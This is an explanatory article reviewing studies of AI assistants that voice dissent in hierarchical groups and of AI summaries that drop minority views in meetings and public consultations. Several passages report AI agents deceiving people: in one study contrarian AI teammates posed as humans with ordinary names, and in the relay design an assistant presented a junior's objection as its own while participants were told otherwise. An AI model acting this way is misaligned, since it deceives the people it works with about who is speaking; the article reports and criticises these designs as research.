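The clinic's receptionist would not repeat her warning in front of her manager, but she might have repeated it to the assistant in a private message. Researchers have tried three ways of getting a view like hers into a discussion. An AI devil's advocate argues against whatever the group is settling on, without knowing what anyone privately thinks. A relay rewords a member's private objection and posts it as the assistant's own. A reflection partner talks with each member alone before the meeting, then leaves them to speak for themselves.

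These methods differ in how much they expose the person who disagrees. A devil's advocate exposes nobody, but it might have questioned the price of the booking software and never mentioned the reminders. A relay would have passed on the receptionist's point about the reminders without naming her. Reflection might have helped her make the point well, but she would still have had to contradict her manager.

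### A system that argues and relays

Lee and colleagues built a system that can both argue and relay. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, had already put an AI devil's advocate into groups that made decisions with AI advice, which groups can rely on too heavily. Lee and colleagues took the idea to groups divided by rank, where the danger is deference to senior people. Their system runs on GPT-4o and steps in after about eight messages, which gives four people time for two comments each. It then works as follows:

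1. The model summarises the consensus in three or four sentences, including people's reasons. Its instructions define a consensus as any position that at least two of the four members share.
2. The software checks for a private message from the junior member that it has not yet used.
3. If it finds one, the model rewords the message as its own opinion, and the software marks the original as used.
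4. If it finds none, the model writes a counterargument. It begins by agreeing with something people have said and then gently questions the consensus.
5. A separate program checks for repetition. It turns sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how similar the lists are.

If the junior wins over one senior, their shared view meets the first step's definition of consensus, and the assistant may start arguing against the person it is supposed to help. Some seniors noticed that the assistant changed its position as the group's opinion moved, so they took it less seriously. Moscovici's blue-slide study suggested that a minority gains influence by holding to one view, which is hard for a devil's advocate that opposes whatever view is popular at the moment.

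### Three seniors and one junior

To test the system, Lee and colleagues recruited 96 people in South Korea and divided them into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" chosen at random. Each group spent 20 minutes in a text chat choosing an employee to promote and another 20 choosing a contractor. The researchers told seniors to protect the company's stability and juniors to prove themselves with bold choices, so that the junior would usually disagree with the rest. They also told everyone that the seniors would decide whether the junior received a bonus, although all participants eventually got the same pay.

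Every group did one task without AI and one with it. In 12 groups, the AI only posted counterarguments. In the other 12, it also relayed the junior's private messages among its counterarguments, so that nobody could tell which messages came from a person. The table shows the juniors' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Juniors' rating | No AI (24 juniors) | Counterarguments (12) | Relay and counterarguments (12) |
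|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Influence on the outcome | 3.54 | 4.08 | 2.42 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome | 3.83 | 5.08 | 3.25 |

Psychological safety is a member's sense that speaking up will not be held against them. Lee and colleagues measured it with one statement, "I feel comfortable expressing my opinions in this group." Counterarguments left juniors more satisfied with the outcome but did not make them feel safer. With the relay, juniors felt less safe, less influential and more marginalised. Seniors' ratings changed little.

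About 80% of final decisions followed the seniors' preferences, so juniors' higher satisfaction did not come from getting their way. Neither task had a correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the AI improved the decisions.

The relay's one apparent benefit was that juniors typed more, an average of 709 characters compared with 578 without AI. But they sent the same number of messages, and the difference in characters was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

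All these results come from 12 juniors in each AI condition, and their ratings varied so much that the average for psychological safety could be wrong by about a point in either direction with the relay, and by more with counterarguments. The evidence for a drop with the relay is stronger than a comparison of averages suggests, because each junior also rated a session without AI. Taking that into account, Lee and colleagues estimate a drop of 1.4 points.

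*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) probably describes the same experiment as the 2026 paper. It reported that counterarguments increased satisfaction among 48 people in 12 groups. These are almost certainly the same 12 groups, because the averages and spreads for psychological safety with AI match those in the 2026 paper to two decimal places, for both juniors and seniors.

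But the earlier paper also reports that those 12 juniors rated their psychological safety at 3.67 in their session without AI. Since all 24 juniors averaged 4.25, the other 12 must have averaged 2 × 4.25 − 3.67 = 4.83. Psychological safety was therefore higher with counterarguments than without AI (4.08 against 3.67), though the difference could easily be chance, and much lower with the relay than without AI (3.17 against 4.83). This means the relay lowered psychological safety by more than the table suggests, and the counterarguments may not have lowered it at all.

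### Why the relay backfired

The simplest explanation is that seniors dismissed the messages. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one of them told the researchers. Nobody loses anything when a group ignores an objection the AI made up, but a junior whose relayed objection is ignored watches their own argument fail and cannot defend it without revealing who wrote it. One junior had expected the AI to give the opinion more weight and felt intimidated when it didn't.

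Juniors also lost authorship of what they wrote. One complained that the AI had made an idea sound too formal, and another wondered who would be responsible if the AI's message changed the decision. This could matter more at work than in an experiment. An employee whose best objections always appear under the assistant's name gets no credit for good judgement, so colleagues have no reason to listen to them more carefully next time.

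The relay was also awkward to use. Juniors had to follow the public chat, study the task and decide what to write privately. Their point could then take up to eight turns to appear, by which time the conversation could have moved on.

Lee and colleagues suggest letting senders preview, edit and approve the reworded message and choose when the assistant posts it. These changes would address the tone and the delay, but other members could still ignore the message, so the researchers also suggest asking every member for a short reply or a quick rating before the group votes.

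The experiment does not show how much of the harm came from the relay itself, because every group with a relay also received the AI's own counterarguments. It also did not test relayed messages with an honest label.

### What the seniors did not know

Lee and colleagues told the seniors that an AI agent was taking part and that its messages came from the AI, which was untrue of the messages it relayed. Only the junior knew that some of the AI's opinions might be a colleague's.

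An ordinary anonymous comment box hides a name but reveals that somebody disagrees. In a group of four where three people have already agreed aloud, everyone can work out who objected. Mixing private objections with invented ones was meant to hide whether anyone disagreed at all. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had presented this design as a way to increase psychological safety, but the experiment found the opposite.

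A company could not easily keep such a feature secret, and it would be wrong to try, since people are entitled to know whether they are answering a colleague or a machine. Once everyone knows about the relay, the protection depends partly on the ratio of invented objections to relayed ones. If the assistant posts three invented objections for every relayed one, a reader can reasonably give each objection a 25% chance of coming from a person.

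The content of a message can give its author away even when the numbers don't. If the assistant asks whether the new software will send reminders to patients on blood thinners, the manager will know the question came from the receptionist, who deals with reminders. Rewording hides a person's style but not their knowledge, and the objections most worth relaying often contain something that only one person knows. Removing that detail would protect the receptionist but leave only a vague worry about the software.

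Relaying also makes a claim harder to check, because colleagues cannot ask its source for details and may assume that the assistant has assessed it. Lee, Kim and colleagues warned in their design paper that amplifying minority opinions without validating them could introduce new biases. Members of the majority could also abuse the channel by sending their own views through the assistant, making it look as if someone else independently supported them.

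A more honest assistant would write, "Someone in this group has asked me to raise the following point." Readers might take the objection more seriously if they knew it came from a person, but they would also learn that there is a dissenter. In a consultation with hundreds of participants, that reveals very little about who it is, but at a meeting of five it may come close to identifying them. Lee and colleagues also raise the possibility of clearly marking human input while keeping it anonymous, but they have not tested it.

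### Invented and sincere dissent

The seniors' habit of discounting the AI fits older research on people who argue for positions they don't hold. Nemeth's theory that dissent makes listeners think more widely is about sincere dissenters. Experiments without AI have tested whether it matters that a devil's advocate is only playing a role.

Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one of these experiments. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and read arguments that the researchers had prepared but presented as other people's. Two of the others agreed with the participant that the award should be low. In some groups another person argued for a high award, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts. Those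 who had faced the devil's advocate tended to think of more support for their original position instead of exploring alternatives.

One possible objection to the earlier experiment is that participants didn't know what the devil's advocate really believed. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) therefore told some participants that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, told others that the advocate disagreed with it, and left others uninformed. They also counted and graded the solutions participants produced, whereas the earlier experiment had looked only at their thoughts. Sincere dissent was more effective than all three kinds of devil's advocate, including the one who really held the assigned view.

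In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people cannot properly argue with someone who is pretending. A sincere dissenter can answer questions, and can concede a point or refuse to. Dissenters who persist even though it is hard on them also show colleagues that they care about the issue.

Everyone knows that an AI devil's advocate is playing a role, and it has no stake in the group's decision, such as which software a clinic buys. Colleagues also can't punish it for disagreeing, whereas people appointed to the same role risk being shunned, especially if they challenge someone powerful. The AI can also show that disagreement is acceptable. One junior participant in Lee and colleagues' experiment felt less alone once the AI was dissenting too.

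When the AI relays a junior member's objection as its own, the seniors see what looks like a software-generated argument, even though the junior sincerely holds it. If people give less thought to opposition they believe is staged, presenting a real objection as the AI's own should weaken it. A direct test would be to post the same objection under a colleague's name in some groups and under the AI's name in others. Lee and colleagues recommend this comparison but have not made it.

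### Borrowing the views of people who are absent

As a compromise between inventing an objection and exposing the person who holds it, an assistant can present the opinions of real people outside the group. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues tried this at Delft University of Technology with discussions of Dutch climate policy. They started from a national survey of more than 12,000 people, grouped respondents with similar answers and had a model write a profile of each group. During a discussion, the assistant chose the profile whose views were most clearly missing, looked up relevant evidence and posted an argument from that perspective.

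The study compared this diversity-seeking assistant with a consensus-seeking one that summarised common ground and suggested compromises. Sixteen students in four groups tried both assistants, discussing a different policy with each. Each discussion had five rounds, and each round had two and a half minutes of chat followed by a half-minute pause for the assistant's message.

With the consensus-seeking assistant, more students moved further in the direction their group already leaned. Two of the four groups became more extreme on average, most clearly a group where three of the four members had opposed the policy at the start. With the diversity-seeking assistant, most groups became more moderate. Students also rated it higher for bringing in new arguments (5.17 versus 3.98) and for easing the pressure to match others (4.50 versus 3.86). However, the diversity-seeking assistant did not increase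 their respect or empathy for people who disagreed.

Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive, which is appropriate given that they studied only four groups. They also had no discussions without AI for comparison, so it is unclear whether one assistant made groups more moderate or the other made them more extreme. Still, the result is a reason for caution about facilitators that look for common ground, because in a group that leans three to one, most of the common ground is among the three.

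Drawing dissent from surveys works best for public questions, where strangers' views are relevant. No national survey would have contained the receptionist's warning. The assistant should present each view as a summary of survey answers rather than as a person, since a model that writes a vivid character may add opinions that no respondent held.

### Better decisions and worse moods

Dissent from an AI might still improve a decision when nobody in the group has a competing view. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hidden profile task about hiring one of three academics. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so no two members of a group began with the same preference.

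After each message, GPT-5 rated from 0 to 100 how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate. It then wrote the highest-scoring kind of message if the score was above 70. The score for devil's advocacy went up when people agreed quickly without raising objections or exploring alternatives. GPT-5 was not told which candidate was best.

Only 15 of the 46 groups without AI chose the best candidate (33%), compared with 26 of 46 (57%) both when the AI wrote to the whole group and when it wrote to each member privately. The facilitator tested by Alsobay and colleagues, which had no devil's advocate, drew out more facts but did not improve decisions. The devil's advocate may not explain this difference, because Córdova and colleagues did not test it separately from the summaries and prompts. They also used smaller groups and a newer model than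 Alsobay and colleagues did.

Their measure of success also complicates the result. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from persuading a last holdout who was wrong. In another meeting the holdout might be the receptionist, so an assistant that helps groups reach agreement does not necessarily protect minorities.

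Opposition can also make people uncomfortable. *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) studied 905 people who joined ten-minute text discussions in groups of three. In many groups, one or two members were AI agents with ordinary names, and the researchers did not reveal this until afterwards. Some agents were supportive, and others were contrarian, questioning assumptions and challenging any emerging consensus.

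People could hardly tell which teammates were AI. They correctly identified 31% of the AI teammates and mistook 28% of the human ones for AI. Even so, people in groups of two humans and one contrarian AI felt less psychologically safe than people in all-human groups, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Independent raters also judged their discussions to be worse. A supportive AI improved the ratings of the discussion but made no clear difference to psychological safety.

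People ranked items for surviving a crash in freezing conditions, a task with expert answers. They improved their own rankings more after a discussion with one contrarian AI than after an all-human discussion. This fits Nemeth's idea that dissent can be useful even when it is unpleasant. However, people who talked with two supportive AIs also improved more than those in all-human groups, so opposition may not have caused the greater improvement.

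The contrarian agents lowered psychological safety, while Lee and colleagues' counterarguments had no clear effect on it. Several differences might explain this. Lee and colleagues' AI was identified as an AI, began by agreeing and waited eight turns between messages. The contrarian agents posed as people, posted about a dozen messages in ten minutes and used more negative and moralising language than the humans did. They also challenged everyone, whereas a junior facing three seniors may welcome an AI that challenges the seniors. Designers who want the benefits of dissent have good reason to make the AI polite and label it as an AI.

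### Helping people think before they meet

Reflection before a meeting avoids the problem of insincere dissent, because the opinions people then voice are their own. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. The groups discussed work requirements for Medicaid (the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes), police use of live facial recognition, or ending federal funding for public broadcasting.

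Everyone first read a neutral briefing. For the next seven minutes, some people talked with an AI reflection partner, some wrote answers to similar questions alone, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The AI asked people to explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and imagine how an opponent might reason. It kept its replies to two or three sentences and did not argue for either side. If someone asked for a fact, it told them to look it up.

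Li and colleagues then scored every relevant message in the group discussion for qualities such as how well people justified their claims and whether they respected counterarguments. Groups that had talked with the AI scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those that had reflected alone. These effects are modest. About 62% of the AI-prepared groups scored above the typical video group, compared with the 50% expected if there were no effect.

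In groups with members on both sides, the advantage over the video was 0.38 standard deviations, but groups whose members all leaned the same way showed no improvement. Reflection can prepare people to handle disagreement but does not create it, so a team that already agrees would need a devil's advocate or an outside opinion.

People who reflected alone in writing ended up with slightly more extreme positions than those who had watched the video, perhaps because they rehearsed the case for what they already believed. Those who talked with the AI reported more empathy for opponents and a better understanding of opponents' reasons than people who had reflected alone.

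Even a neutral AI partner could steer people's opinions. Before the discussion, 30% of the people who had talked with the AI had changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17% of those who had watched the video. By the end, though, people in all three conditions had changed their minds by similar amounts and in the same direction. The AI seems to have brought forward changes that the discussion would have caused anyway.

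Opinions within groups also moved closer together during discussion, and did so most after the AI conversations. The gap between the two most extreme members shrank by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 points after the video. People reported these opinions in a private survey, so they are unlikely to have been merely complying. Li and colleagues see the narrowing as a sign of deeper consensus. Whether it is good for a minority depends on who moved and why.

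Gemma 4 was both the reflection partner and the model that scored the discussions, so its scores might have favoured the kind of arguments its own questions encourage. The researchers compared a sample of the scores with another model's and with human judgements and found good agreement, which makes this bias less likely but doesn't rule it out. The participants were also anonymous strangers with no manager among them, so while the experiment shows that reflection can improve how people argue, it doesn't show that reflection gives a junior employee the courage to disagree.

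### Choosing a method

No experiment has compared all three methods in the same kind of group. The recommendations below combine the results above with some judgement about risk.

| Situation | Method | Precautions |
|---|---|---|
| A group agrees quickly and nobody has objected | AI devil's advocate | Label it as AI, ask one specific question, and require an answer before the decision |
| Members disagree and can say so safely | Guided reflection before the meeting | Keep the conversations private and ask questions without suggesting answers |
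| A public issue affects people who are not present | Views from a survey or consultation | Show where the views come from and do not invent personal details |
| Open dissent could cost someone their job | Relay that tells readers a person is behind the message | Tell everyone the channel exists, and let the sender approve the wording and timing |

The relay should be a last resort, and it may offer too little protection in a very small group. Someone who fears losing their job might be safer speaking to a trusted person outside the chain of command, who can investigate the problem without quoting anyone.

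The clinic could have used a simpler approach. A few minutes of guided reflection beforehand might have helped the receptionist separate what she knew, that the old software sent reminders, from what nobody had checked. Whenever a group is about to replace a system, the assistant could also ask which of the old system's functions nobody has tested in the new one. If it asks every time, the question doesn't suggest that anyone has complained, and the receptionist can answer in her own name.

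## Summarising a discussion without dropping the minority

Suppose the assistant asks which functions of the old software nobody has tested in the new one, and this time the receptionist explains the reminders. Her point can still disappear before the recap, when software transcribes her speech and labels the speaker, or when a model groups her remark with others and shortens the result.

### From speech to text

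Speech recognition makes more mistakes with some people than with others. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford University tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The systems averaged 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. In 2024, Koenecke and other colleagues reported that OpenAI's Whisper invented whole phrases in about 1% of the audio segments they tested, and did so more often when speakers paused for longer, as people with the language disorder aphasia tend to do. Recognisers have improved since these tests, but a lower average error rate can hide a gap between speakers, so a team should check the rate for each of its members.

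Transcription errors also do more damage to views that few people voice. Suppose each word has a 35% chance of being transcribed wrongly, independently of the others. The phrase "blood thinner reminders" would then survive intact about 27% of the time. If four people each said it once, the chance of it appearing correctly at least once would be about 72%. Only the receptionist says it, so the chance stays at 27%.

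Wrong speaker labels can make an open doubt look resolved. If a receptionist raises a doubt, the manager sets a date anyway, and the software labels both voices as the manager's, the manager appears to have settled their own doubt. The group also appears to have one fewer dissenter. An assistant that isn't sure who spoke should keep the remark and leave the name blank.

Written consultations avoid these errors but lose contributions in other ways. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, collected 42.3 million public comments on rules proposed by 44 US federal agencies. Only about 71% yielded usable text, because some records were unreachable and software could not read some of the PDFs. For the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the figure was 43%. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, found that the US government's official data interface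 for public comments gave no way to download attachments, so a team that relied on it would miss everyone who had attached a letter. A summary of a consultation should therefore start by stating how many contributions the software could not read.

### Sorting comments into themes

When there are too many comments to list, a model usually sorts them into themes and summarises each one. Najera and colleagues tested this step on 1,260 comments about a US Department of Agriculture proposal on what shops that accept food-assistance benefits must stock. Four models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium) labelled each comment as supporting or opposing the rule and named its main argument in a word or two.

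All four models were good at telling support from opposition, with average accuracies between 93% and 96% on 150 comments the researchers had labelled. But they organised the arguments very differently, with GPT-5.4 finding 237 themes on average and Mistral 137. The researchers then had the models use 17 categories experts had drawn up for the same consultation. The table shows how often the four models agreed.

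| How the models sorted a comment | Themes of their own | Experts' 17 categories |
|---|---|---|
| All four chose the same theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| They split between two themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| They chose three or four themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| They disagreed on support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

Some of the disagreement in the first column may be just a difference in wording. Najera and colleagues grouped similar labels before counting, but the result depends on how similar two labels must be to count as one, and they found no principled way to set that threshold.

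In one comment, a convenience-store worker opposed the rule because shops that had to keep a fixed number of items on display would throw away spoiled food. Gemini labelled the comment "Inventory waste", while the other three models chose labels about the burden on small shops. All of these labels are fair, but an official learns little from reading only that small shops object. If the summary mentions spoilage, the official could change the display requirement for perishable food.

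Fixed categories make the models agree more often, but they can exclude unusual arguments in advance. The experts had built theirs from a random sample of 303 comments. A reason that only one of the 1,260 commenters gave had a 76% chance of falling outside that sample, and a model using those categories would then have to put it under a different reason. Adding an "other" category and having a person read what goes into it is an easy way to help catch such arguments.

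Choosing the model that best identified support and opposition would not have given the closest match to the researchers' categories. Mistral was the most accurate of the four models at identifying support and opposition when it named its own themes, but it matched the researchers' choice of expert category only 41% of the time, compared with 70% for Gemini. These results come from one consultation and were measured against a single set of labels.

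Removing duplicates can lose minority views too. To limit the effect of letter-writing campaigns, Spangher and colleagues grouped near-identical comments and extracted arguments from one representative comment in each group. This is a sensible way to handle a million copies of one letter, but if one sender added a sentence about her dialysis appointments, the representative letter may not contain it. Software can compare each copy with the template and keep whatever the sender added.

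### What DeliberationBank measured

The fullest test of the writing step is DeliberationBank, which Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* They asked ten questions, half yes-or-no and half open, on subjects such as tariffs, refugees, tipping and how AI had changed people's lives. For each question, 300 Americans wrote an opinion. Five models then produced 750 summaries of these 3,000 opinions.

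The researchers then recruited 4,500 other people, six for each summary. Each person first wrote his or her own opinion on the question, then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on four points:

- representativeness, or how far it reflected the rater's own view
- how informative it was
- how neutral it was
- whether the rater would approve of policymakers using it.

Each rater also compared the summary with a second one. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, on 3,600 of these sets of ratings to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. They used it to score summaries by 18 models.

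GPT-5 mini had the highest average score, 0.622 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B had the lowest, 0.550. Scores improved as the models received more opinions, then levelled off at about 100 opinions.

The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on whether tariffs would help or harm the country and another 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. They asked each writer whether they thought their view differed from most people's in the US, and counted those who said yes as the minority. Every model's summaries represented the minority less well than everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. When the researchers split people at random instead, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002.

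A gap of 0.08 is larger than it sounds, at about two-thirds of a point on the 1-to-5 rating scale. Those ratings occupy only the range from 0.25 to 0.75, because the researchers left room at both ends for the comparisons, so one point equals 0.125. The gap is also slightly larger than the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models, so changing the task may help a minority more than changing the model.

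The instructions asked for "an overall summary of the comments" and did not mention minority views. The results therefore show what models do by default, which is how many people will use them, but not what they could do if asked to include every distinct position.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the larger gap on tariffs to the small number of people who placed themselves in the minority. They also list bias from the order of opinions as a weakness, which would matter in a meeting where the manager always speaks first. However, they found no consistent effect when they tested order directly in two models. The direct test is better evidence, although it didn't cover the other 16 models. Developers can test their own models by shuffling the opinions and comparing the summaries.

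### Two kinds of minority

Asking people whether they are in a minority measures how they see themselves. Zhu and colleagues also defined the minority using the opinions themselves. The two minority groups overlapped by less than 10%.

The overlap may be this small for several reasons. People often misjudge how common their views are. Someone surrounded by opponents of tariffs may feel alone in supporting them while half the country agrees. A question about personal experience may have no majority answer, so people have to guess whether their own answer is unusual. And a person can share the popular conclusion for a reason that nobody else has given. The receptionist was content with the new software and agreed to the date, so if asked, she might well have said that her view didn't differ from her colleagues', even though the content of her remark was unusual.

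An assistant summarising a discussion should search the transcript for points that only one or two people made, since those people may not feel outnumbered. It should also ask participants whether they feel ignored, because a search for unusual points would miss people who feel that way even though many others agree with them.

### How far to trust the judge

Asking a chatbot whether its summary was fair to everyone is a weak check. On the 900 sets held back for testing, scores from the best general-purpose model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an average correlation of about 0.20 with people's ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. DeliberationJudge's scores averaged about 0.48. On representativeness alone, DeliberationJudge reached 0.47, and GPT-5 reached 0.37 after seeing five worked examples.

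A correlation of 0.47 is too low to judge whether a summary represents any one person. Averages over hundreds of people are more reliable because random errors cancel out, and the tiny differences between random groups confirm that they did. But comparing random groups can't reveal a systematic error. If DeliberationJudge gives low scores to opinions in unusual wording, even when the summary covers them, that alone would produce a gap between minority and majority. Having people from both groups rate the same summaries would show whether the gap is real.

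The judge also had an advantage because it had been trained on ratings for both of the questions used to study minorities. On two new subjects, phones in schools and flexible working, its correlation with people's ratings of representativeness dropped to 0.20. If a council used it on a parking dispute, the correlation would probably be closer to 0.20.

### Losing a reason can mean losing a group

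Summaries of public comments matter because officials act on them. At least seven US federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. They matched comments to the parts of rules that agencies later changed, and found that the agency had used a comment's wording directly in 11% of cases, or 26% for newly added parts. A language model classified the cases, and people who checked a sample of the direct borrowings upheld 80% of them.

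Different groups of commenters also make different kinds of arguments. In DOCKET, 63% of comments from industry were mainly about economic costs and benefits, 67% of those from law firms were about legal authority, and 39% of those from labour unions were about safety. Individuals spread their comments most widely, with 35% on the environment, 20% on health and 12% on fairness. Keeping the legal and economic arguments in a summary and compressing the rest into "other concerns" therefore in effect removes particular groups of people, even if the summary doesn't name any groups.

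Models may tend to drop minority views. Spangher and colleagues gave several models 558 sets of proposed rules and asked how each rule should change. About 60% of GPT-5 mini's points were procedural, compared with 16% of the points people made. Arguments from personal experience fell from 6% to under 1%. When a model and a real commenter addressed the same point, most models agreed most often with government bodies and least often with unions. Telling a model to write as a union member changed its position more than its arguments.

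Spangher and colleagues suggest that a summarising tool with the same habits would tell an agency what a typical lawyer would have said. This is an inference, because their models wrote comments from scratch. A summariser works from the union's letter, and their results suggest that information helps more than role-play. Real people had also made 18% of GPT-5's points, a share that rose to 25% when the model was given extracts from other comments and to 20% when it was given personas. Still, the test suggests that readers of a summary can look for personal experience turned into procedure. For example, a summary could easily turn "My mother missed two blood tests" into "Commenters requested clarification of notification requirements".

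### Ten comments, three summaries

Suppose the clinic asks ten patients about replacing telephone booking with an app. Seven support it, five because the telephone queue is too long and two because they could book in the evening. Two oppose it because they have no smartphone. The tenth takes no side but asks whether the app will still remind her about the blood tests she needs while taking blood thinners. An assistant could summarise these comments in three ways.

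**Prose:** "Patients welcomed the booking app, which they expect to save time. A few raised concerns about access."

**Percentages:** "70% support the app, 20% oppose it and 10% are unsure."

A summary can report how many people hold each view and why, as in "Ten patients replied. Seven support the app, five because of the telephone queue and two because they could book in the evening. Two oppose it because they have no smartphone. One takes no side but asks whether the app will send reminders for blood tests, which nobody has checked."

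| Summary | What the manager learns about numbers | What the manager learns about reasons | Likely next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | More people are for it than against | It saves time; "access" could mean anything | Launch the app |
| Percentages | The split, but not that only ten people replied | Nothing | Launch the app |
| Counts with reasons | The split and the number of replies | Every reason and who shares it | Keep a telephone line and check the reminders |

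None of the three versions contains a false statement. But the prose version leaves out the tenth patient, and the percentages make her look undecided. Her question is the only one of the ten comments that concerns a medical risk, so ranking by support would put the most urgent item last.

The instructions in DeliberationBank pushed models towards the second kind of summary by telling them to leave out the number of participants and give any statistics as percentages. When a manager has only ten replies, this hides the important fact that one more opponent would have changed the figures by ten points.

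The third version is nearly three times as long as the first, so in a large consultation a short summary could link to a full list of distinct reasons, with any risk of serious harm listed first. In the experiment by Govers and colleagues, percentage breakdowns made readers conform more to the majority. If readers have yet to vote, the assistant can show them the reasons first and hold back the counts until they have voted.

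### Deciding what to include before writing

In the first two summaries, the model decided what mattered while it was composing sentences. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, separate these jobs. They tested their method on film reviews, with an average of 94 reviews for each of 914 films:

1. A model reads each review and records whether it is positive or negative about seven aspects, such as plot, script and pacing.
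2. Ordinary software considers every possible overall verdict, meaning every combination of good and bad across the seven aspects. There are 2⁷, or 128.
3. For each combination *w*, it adds up the disagreement with all the critics, *D*(*w*) = Σ*d*(*w*, *c*), where *d* counts the aspects on which critic *c* gave the opposite verdict. It ignores aspects that a critic did not mention.
4. It picks the combination with the smallest total. If several tie, it averages them.
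5. A model turns each verdict into a sentence and joins the sentences into a summary.

GPT-4.1 then scored the summaries out of ten on criteria that included how clearly they expressed disagreement between critics. The comparison method was Fusion-of-N, in which a model receives all the reviews at once and combines them as it writes.

| Model writing the summary | Combining while writing | Merging beliefs first |
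|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| Llama 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

The method considerably improved the two Llama models' summaries, made little difference to the Qwen models' and made GPT-5's worse. Part of the Llama improvement came from fixing basic failures, such as both models responding to one film's reviews with programming instructions instead of a summary. Aghaebe and colleagues also read the summaries of 50 films themselves and reported that merging reduced the loss of minority views.

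The arithmetic gives reason to doubt this. Total disagreement is a sum over separate aspects, so the software can minimise it one aspect at a time. If seven critics praise the plot and three criticise it, the verdict "good" disagrees with three critics and "bad" with seven, so "good" wins. The writing model then receives the same verdict as if all ten had praised the plot. When each opinion is a plain yes or no, as here, and no extra rules link the aspects, the method is a majority vote on each aspect, and the minority view is lost unless there is a tie. The summaries do contrast different aspects, such as strong acting and a weak script, and GPT-4.1 may have given credit for these contrasts as if they were disagreements between critics.

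Applied to the clinic's ten comments, the method would produce a summary that omits the two opponents' view on whether the app is a good idea. On access for people without smartphones, the summary would give only their view, because nobody else raised the issue. It would include the question about reminders only if "reminders" was on the list of aspects, and Aghaebe and colleagues drew up their list from topics that came up often.

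The separation is still worth keeping, provided the software passes on the counts as well as the winner. Aghaebe and colleagues describe a related approach by Huang and colleagues (2025), in which models worked out how common each opinion was before writing. This improved the coverage of minority opinions in larger models, but less reliably in small ones, which had trouble counting. Ordinary software can do the counting instead. A model would extract each position, its reason and the name of the person who gave it, and the software would merge entries only if both the position and the reason matched. It would count people rather than mentions, so someone who makes a point five times counts once. The model would then have to give every entry at least a clause in the summary.

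### A fixed place for dissent

A recap can have a fixed section for objections and unanswered questions, much as courts publish dissenting opinions alongside their judgments. The main advantage is that omissions become easier to notice. The clinic's first recap left the subject out, so the receptionist had no false statement to correct. If it had included the line "Objections and unanswered questions: none", she would have seen at once that it was wrong.

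The heading should include unanswered questions because many of the points groups lose are not objections. The receptionist accepted the date and the tenth patient took no side, so a section for "opposing views" might have left out both. A recap, unlike a joint statement, does not need everyone's agreement, so the assistant has no reason to soften the points under this heading.

A compulsory section for minority views can also lead a model to report disagreement that doesn't exist. If everyone agrees, it might present a passing joke as an objection. The instructions should say that "none" is an acceptable answer, and every entry should include the number of people who hold the view and the words it is based on. This also limits false balance, since a reader can see that one person in two hundred made a claim and offered no evidence for it. A trial would be needed to find out whether such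 a section changes what groups decide.

### Links to the source

Beth Simone Noveck argues in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026) that governments using AI to listen to the public should be able to trace its output to the evidence, and that the people it represents should be able to contest it. The simplest way to make a summary traceable is to link each sentence to the remarks behind it. For a meeting, the link could open the transcript and play the recording from a few seconds before the remark, so readers could also catch a transcription error or a wrong name.

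Linking each sentence of the summary to its source lets readers catch invented or distorted claims, but not omissions. To make omissions visible, the assistant also needs to link every contribution to the summary sentence that covers it. A person can then read a list of the contributions that have no link. In the clinic's first recap, every sentence could have been correctly linked to the transcript, and only links from the contributions to the summary would have shown that the receptionist's remark was missing.

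Software that makes such links automatically will miss some. Spangher and colleagues' software found 88% of about 1,200 known links when tested on a 2017 proceeding in which the Federal Communications Commission had, unusually, cited individual comments. An unlinked comment is therefore a reason to check for an omission, not proof of one.

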